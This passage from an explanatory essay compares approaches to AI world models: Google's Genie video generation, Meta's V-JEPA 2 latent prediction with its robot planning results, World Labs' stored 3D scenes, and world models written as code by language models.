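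That advantage may shrink as AI gets better at building conventional simulators. Rao describes Argon reconstructing a scene as a calibrated physics simulation from a robot's camera feed, a video or even a sketch on paper. A developer could then get variety as well as stored positions, adjustable friction and exact rewards. Generated worlds would keep their strongest advantage in scenes that physics engines handle badly, such as scenes with cloth, liquids or crowds, where it is also especially hard to check whether the generated outcome is right.

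## Other ways to build a world model

The virtual pedal bin that Argon built in a physics engine was also a world model. It predicted what would happen when the robot stepped on the pedal, but didn't generate video. Several research groups agree with Google that AGI needs world models but doubt that generating pixels is the way to get them. Some want to predict only a compressed description of the future. Others store the scene as 3D geometry or have a language model write the simulator as a program.

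### Predicting a description instead of a picture

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years, is the best-known critic of world models that generate pixels. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a latent representation of what comes next rather than its pixels. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-wrote, contrasts the predictable path of a moving object with the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, which a model can't predict.

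One standard way to score a generative model is to count the bits of surprise in what happens next, where lower is better. Suppose a ball rolls towards a wall beneath a tree with 1,000 leaves, and each leaf is equally likely to swing left or right. Even a perfect model scores 1,000 bits, one for each leaf. A model that gives equal odds to the ball bouncing off the wall and passing through it scores about 1,001. Learning that walls are solid therefore improves the score by only 0.1%, although it is the most useful thing to learn from the clip.

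V-JEPA 2, the largest test of LeCun's idea that Meta has described in detail, learned from over a million hours of internet video. Its training repeats these steps:

1. Cut a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hide some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are the latent representation.
3. A predictor receives those lists and the locations of the hidden blocks, and guesses the lists that belong there.
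4. A second copy of the encoder sees the whole clip and supplies the correct lists.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the guesses closer to the correct lists.

In symbols, if $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the full clip and $\Delta$ marks the hidden places, training minimises

$$\left\| P_\phi\bigl(\Delta, E_\theta(x)\bigr) - \text{sg}\bigl(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\bigr) \right\|_1$$

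where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and the bars mean adding up the sizes of all the differences. The encoder improves only by recording things that help to predict the hidden parts. The direction of a rolling ball helps a lot. The angle of one leaf helps hardly at all, so the encoder has little reason to keep it.

### How JEPA avoids collapse

This training method can fail in a way researchers call collapse. If the encoder gave the same list of numbers for every clip, the predictor could always guess it correctly, and the error would be zero even though the model had learned nothing.

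V-JEPA 2 has two defences against it. The "sg" in the formula stands for stop-gradient, which means that training moves the guess towards the correct list but never moves the correct list towards the guess. The second copy of the encoder also changes slowly, because its parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the main encoder's parameters $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

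If $m$ is 0.999, for example, the copy moves only a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder at each update, so the two encoders can't quickly converge on the same useless output.

Both defences make collapse unlikely but not impossible, since a constant list would still have zero error. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a more direct remedy, LeJEPA, which penalises the representations of different images unless they spread out evenly in a bell-shaped cloud. A constant list has no spread, so it incurs a large penalty.

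V-JEPA 2's representation didn't collapse. A small classifier using it identified the action in 77.3% of clips from a standard test of fine movements, such as pushing something from left to right. With a constant representation, the classifier could have done no better than giving the same answer for every clip.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

The model described so far can't plan, because it has no information about actions. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the position of its gripper in each frame. The recordings included failures and had no labels for the task or for success. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the representation will change if the gripper moves in a given way.

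To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. The system encodes this picture as $z_g$ and looks for the sequence of actions $a_{1:T}$ whose predicted result comes closest to it:

$$\min_{a_{1:T}} \left\| P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \right\|_1$$

Here $z$ is the representation of the current camera image and $s$ is the position of the gripper. The system tries hundreds of random actions, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes one move, takes a new picture and plans again.

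The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, trying each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million recorded demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
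| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per task, a measured rate of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

The comparison with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, is more relevant to Genie. Assran and colleagues trained Cosmos further on the same robot recordings and used it to plan in the same way in one of the laboratories. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials and, like V-JEPA 2-AC, grasped a box in 20%. But it never grasped a cup or picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%.

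Cosmos was also much slower. It took four minutes to choose each move, so picking up and placing one object would have taken over an hour. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, although it considered ten times as many candidates. Cosmos therefore spent about 0.3 seconds on each candidate and V-JEPA 2-AC about 0.002 seconds, a 150-fold difference.

The result is strong evidence that latent prediction takes less computation for this kind of planning, but weaker evidence that generation caused Cosmos to fail. Cosmos had 7 billion parameters, while V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor had 300 million. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so someone with more practice might have got better results. Cosmos and Genie also work with compressed frames, but a generator's compressed frame must contain enough to rebuild the picture, including details such as leaves.

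Faster generators have since appeared, but speed remains a problem for this method. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts in steps of a quarter of a second and evaluates 8,000 candidates per move. A generator that runs in real time, like Genie 3, would need about 33 minutes to simulate them one after another. The system could run them in parallel on more hardware, or test only a few sensible plans, as the agents in *World-in-World* did.

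V-JEPA 2-AC also has serious limitations. Like Genie, it suffers from drift, so its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. The researchers moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, so the system didn't have to do the hardest part of the planning.

### What AMI Labs has published

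LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. It has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun explained in a July talk why he considers large language models a dead end. His colleague Pascale Fung makes a similar case against video generators. 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, a Chinese report from a machine-learning conference the same month, states in its summary line that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models.

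AMI's public record so far is mostly research. In September Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, told a conference panel that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch article. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships, but does not appear to have released a general-purpose model that outsiders could compare with Genie 4.

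The papers do show which problems the researchers are working on. LeCun co-wrote at least three 2026 papers on planning with latent world models, all cited in *CriticJEPA* (2026). Two of them are about hierarchical planning, in which a coarse model picks intermediate goals and a finer one works out the moves between them. Rabbat also co-wrote one of the two, H-JEPA. Hierarchical planning could replace the intermediate pictures that people had to supply to V-JEPA 2-AC. It also leaves fewer sequences to consider. A robot with ten options at each of 18 steps has $10^{18}$ possible sequences, but only 3 million if the steps are split into three separate stretches of six.

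Tech Times reports that other papers from LeCun's circle, from late May, gave mathematical support to JEPA's training target but also showed that current models are still brittle.

LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end now looks wrong for non-physical tasks, because they have helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and can play unfamiliar games perfectly. He could still be right that they are a poor route to physical skill, and his case against predicting every pixel doesn't depend on his being right about language models.

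### The case for keeping generation

The most thorough reply to LeCun comes from Eric Xing and three colleagues in *Critiques of World Models* (2025). They agree that a world model should predict in a latent representation, and that its purpose is to help an agent reason about possible actions. But they argue that the model should also learn to turn its prediction back into an observation, and that training should compare this with what really happened. If $D$ is a decoder that does this, the two training errors are, in simplified form,

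$$\underbrace{\left\|P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1})\right\|}_{\text{JEPA}} \qquad \underbrace{\left\|D\bigl(P(E(x_t), a_t)\bigr) - x_{t+1}\right\|}_{\text{generative}}$$

An encoder that outputs the same list of numbers for every input makes the JEPA error zero. It can't do the same for the generative error, because no decoder can produce the right pictures of both a kitchen and a ski slope from the same numbers. Comparing predictions with real observations therefore keeps information about the world in the representation, whereas JEPA needs extra measures to do so.

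V-JEPA 2's results show that those measures can prevent total collapse. A more serious worry is that a representation will lose one important detail while keeping the rest. Suppose the encoder drops hairline cracks because they rarely help to predict anything. A robot that relies on it will pick up a cracked glass the same way as a sound one, and the training error will not reveal the omission. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that a world model of this kind is limited by the information its representation contains. A generator is under more pressure to keep the crack because it has to draw it, although generators also lose details, as Genie 4's unwanted motorcycle helmet shows.

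Xing and colleagues also argue that JEPA doesn't escape the problems of predicting step by step. It still feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so errors accumulate even when they aren't visible. They favour combining continuous representations, which suit movement, with discrete ones such as words, which suit longer chains of reasoning. They have an interest in this conclusion, since their essay proposes their own generative design, PAN.

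Generated video has two practical advantages that matter for the training claim. First, people can watch it, so the Veo team could see the problem when a generated robot touched somebody's hand while reaching for a block. V-JEPA 2-AC's prediction would have been a grid of numbers. Second, generated video works with any agent that takes images as input. SIMA 2 could enter Genie 3's worlds because it already took in images from games, but an agent could practise inside V-JEPA 2-AC only if it used the same encoder.

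### Storing the scene as geometry

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, co-founded World Labs in 2024. The company's main product, Marble, turns text, images or video into a 3D scene that users can explore and export to other software. Marble can store the scene as a very large number of Gaussian splats, which are soft-edged blobs that each have a position, shape, colour and opacity.

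To draw a view, the computer sorts the blobs along each line of sight from front to back and blends them:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity. If a red blob with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a solid blue one, the pixel is 60% red and 40% blue.

The picture depends only on the stored blobs and the camera's position, so a user who leaves a room and returns an hour later finds exactly the same furniture. Genie has to learn this persistence and gradually loses it. Viewing the scene also takes much less computing power than running Genie, and an ordinary graphics card can draw it.

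However, stored geometry can also preserve mistakes. If Marble receives one photograph of a kitchen, it has to invent whatever lies behind the fridge, and the invention stays permanently. That consistency is enough for an agent to learn to search a room thoroughly, which is difficult in a world that changes when the agent looks away, but it doesn't make the room an accurate copy of the real kitchen.

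The bigger gap is that the scene is static. The blobs on a table contain no information about which of them belong to a cup, how heavy the cup is or whether it would break. A developer has to divide the scene into objects, give them physical properties and hand them to a physics engine. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would reserve the term "world model" for systems that represent a state, model how it changes and make testable predictions. A static scene does only the first of these. Rivas and colleagues at Google draw the same contrast in favour of their own Genie 3, which they set apart from "static 3D snapshots" because it generates the path ahead as the user moves and simulates interactions on the way.

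In October 2025 World Labs, which also uses stored geometry, presented RTFM, a system that generates video frames in real time without an explicit 3D model. RTFM records the camera position of each frame it generates. When it needs to draw a place again, it retrieves frames from nearby positions, however long ago it generated them. It still has to infer what the new view should look like. A similar method might help Genie redraw objects that have dropped out of its one-minute memory.

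### Writing the world as a program

A language model can also write the world model as ordinary code. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) describes how this works for games. The language model receives the rules in plain English and some recordings of play, and writes a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. Every recorded move then becomes a test of the function. In noughts and crosses, for example, the function has to put an X in the square the player chose and leave the other squares unchanged.

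If the program fails, the language model receives a description of the error and tries again. A search procedure keeps many versions of the program and selects which one to revise next, balancing versions that pass most tests against those it has hardly explored. Once the program is good enough, the agent uses it to simulate many possible games and picks the move that tends to turn out best.

Checking is harder when chance is involved. In an example of Murphy's, the real game uses a four-sided die, but the program simulates a six-sided one. Suppose the recordings contain ten rolls, all between 1 and 4 and including at least one 4. Adding a program with a three-sided die for comparison gives:

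| Die in the program | Could it produce these rolls? | Probability of this exact sequence |
|---|---|---|
| three-sided | no | 0 |
| four-sided | yes | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| six-sided | yes | 1 in 60,466,176 |

A test that asks only whether the recorded rolls were possible would catch the three-sided die but pass the six-sided one. The probabilities separate them, because the six-sided program wastes a third of its probability on fives and sixes that never come up. Each roll makes the four-sided die 1.5 times as likely relative to the six-sided one, so after ten rolls the ratio is

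$$\frac{(1/4)^{10}}{(1/6)^{10}} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

and after 20 rolls it is over 3,000. The same check would distinguish a program in which glasses break 60% of the time from one in which they break 90% of the time, given enough recorded drops. Once the check has found the error, somebody can correct it by changing one number. Nobody can open Genie and change its breakage rate.

Hidden information makes the program harder to write. In a card game where the agent sees only its own hand, the language model also has to write a function that guesses the unseen cards and moves. This function is tested by replaying its guesses through the program and checking whether they produce what the agent saw. Murphy reports that getting such programs right took hundreds of attempts when the recordings never revealed the hidden cards, and that gin rummy was too hard even when the recordings did reveal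 them.

For a large collection of text-based games, Murphy settled for a partial world model that predicts only whether a move is legal. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, made legal moves in chess only 84% of the time, and illegal moves had caused 78% of its losses in one chess competition. When the learned model checked its moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash made only legal moves in all 145 games tested, and it beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games.

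Newer models are much better at this, as GPT-6 Astra showed when it wrote its own simulators for ARC-AGI-3. Argon's pedal bin applies the idea to the physical world, but MuJoCo already contained the laws of motion, so Argon had to supply only the scene.

Defenders of generated video can answer that games are unusually easy to put into code. A chessboard has 64 squares and a few kinds of piece, but nobody knows how to write down the state of a crumpled towel or a crowd leaving a stadium both briefly and accurately. A program also can't read a camera image by itself, so another system has to work out the state first, and an error there will make the simulation wrong even if the program is perfect.

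### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Persistence | Accuracy | Variety | Cost | Use for planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated video (Genie) | learned, and declines during a session | usually plausible, but unreliable in rare cases and long chains of events | very wide | high for every second of play | slow, but people can watch the result |
| Latent prediction (V-JEPA 2) | little tested, since the robot looks again after each move | good enough for simple handling, worse further ahead | wide for video, narrow for actions | low per prediction | its main purpose |
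| Stored 3D scene (Marble) | guaranteed for things that don't move | depends on how much of the place the input shows | many places, but no events | paid mostly once, when building the scene | routes and viewpoints only, unless developers add physics |
| Code | guaranteed by the stored state | exact if the rules are right | whatever somebody can describe in code | many attempts to write, then very low | excellent for games and other well-defined problems |

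Nobody has tested all four approaches on the same tasks, so the table compares tendencies rather than measured scores. Still, there is a good reason to combine Genie with code and stored scenes. Genie's main strength is variety, which they lack, and they easily provide the persistence and exact rules that Genie is weak at.

### Hybrids and the role of Gemini

Google seems to be heading in this direction. At the Genie 4 launch, Tejas Kulkarni predicted hybrid world models with "Gemini writing code and text, and Genie ingesting that in real time", according to a TechCrunch article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). Genie would simulate reality "at different levels of abstraction".

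One way to build such a system would be for Gemini to write a program $f$ that keeps track of the state, and for Genie to draw the result:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim p(x \mid s_{t+1},\ x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The sword in the cellar would stay where the player dropped it, because its position would be stored in $s$. In a game of checkers, the program would determine which moves were legal, and Genie would generate the robot's arm, the lighting and the sound of the pieces. The program could also calculate rewards from the stored state, so no judge would have to guess from the frames whether the agent had succeeded. Genie might still draw something other than what the program specified, such as the sword on the wrong shelf.

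Kulkarni was talking about the future, and Google has not described any stored state of this kind in Genie 4.

Genie 4's reliance on Gemini partly supports the critics' claim about its understanding. If Genie had learned enough about cause and effect from video, it should have less need for a language model to put events in order. But using Gemini doesn't prove that Genie lacks this knowledge. Users type vague requests that something has to interpret, and it would be wasteful to make a video model relearn what Gemini has already learned. The arrangement is also awkward for LeCun, because Google added a language model to make Genie's worlds more coherent, and he considers language models a dead end.

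The reliance on Gemini doesn't by itself support or undermine the training claim, because the effect depends on what Gemini sends. If it sends a caption in which the liquid lands in the well, a robot could learn that aiming doesn't matter. The robot would have a reason to aim if Gemini instead sent a program that calculates where the liquid lands from the pipette's position.
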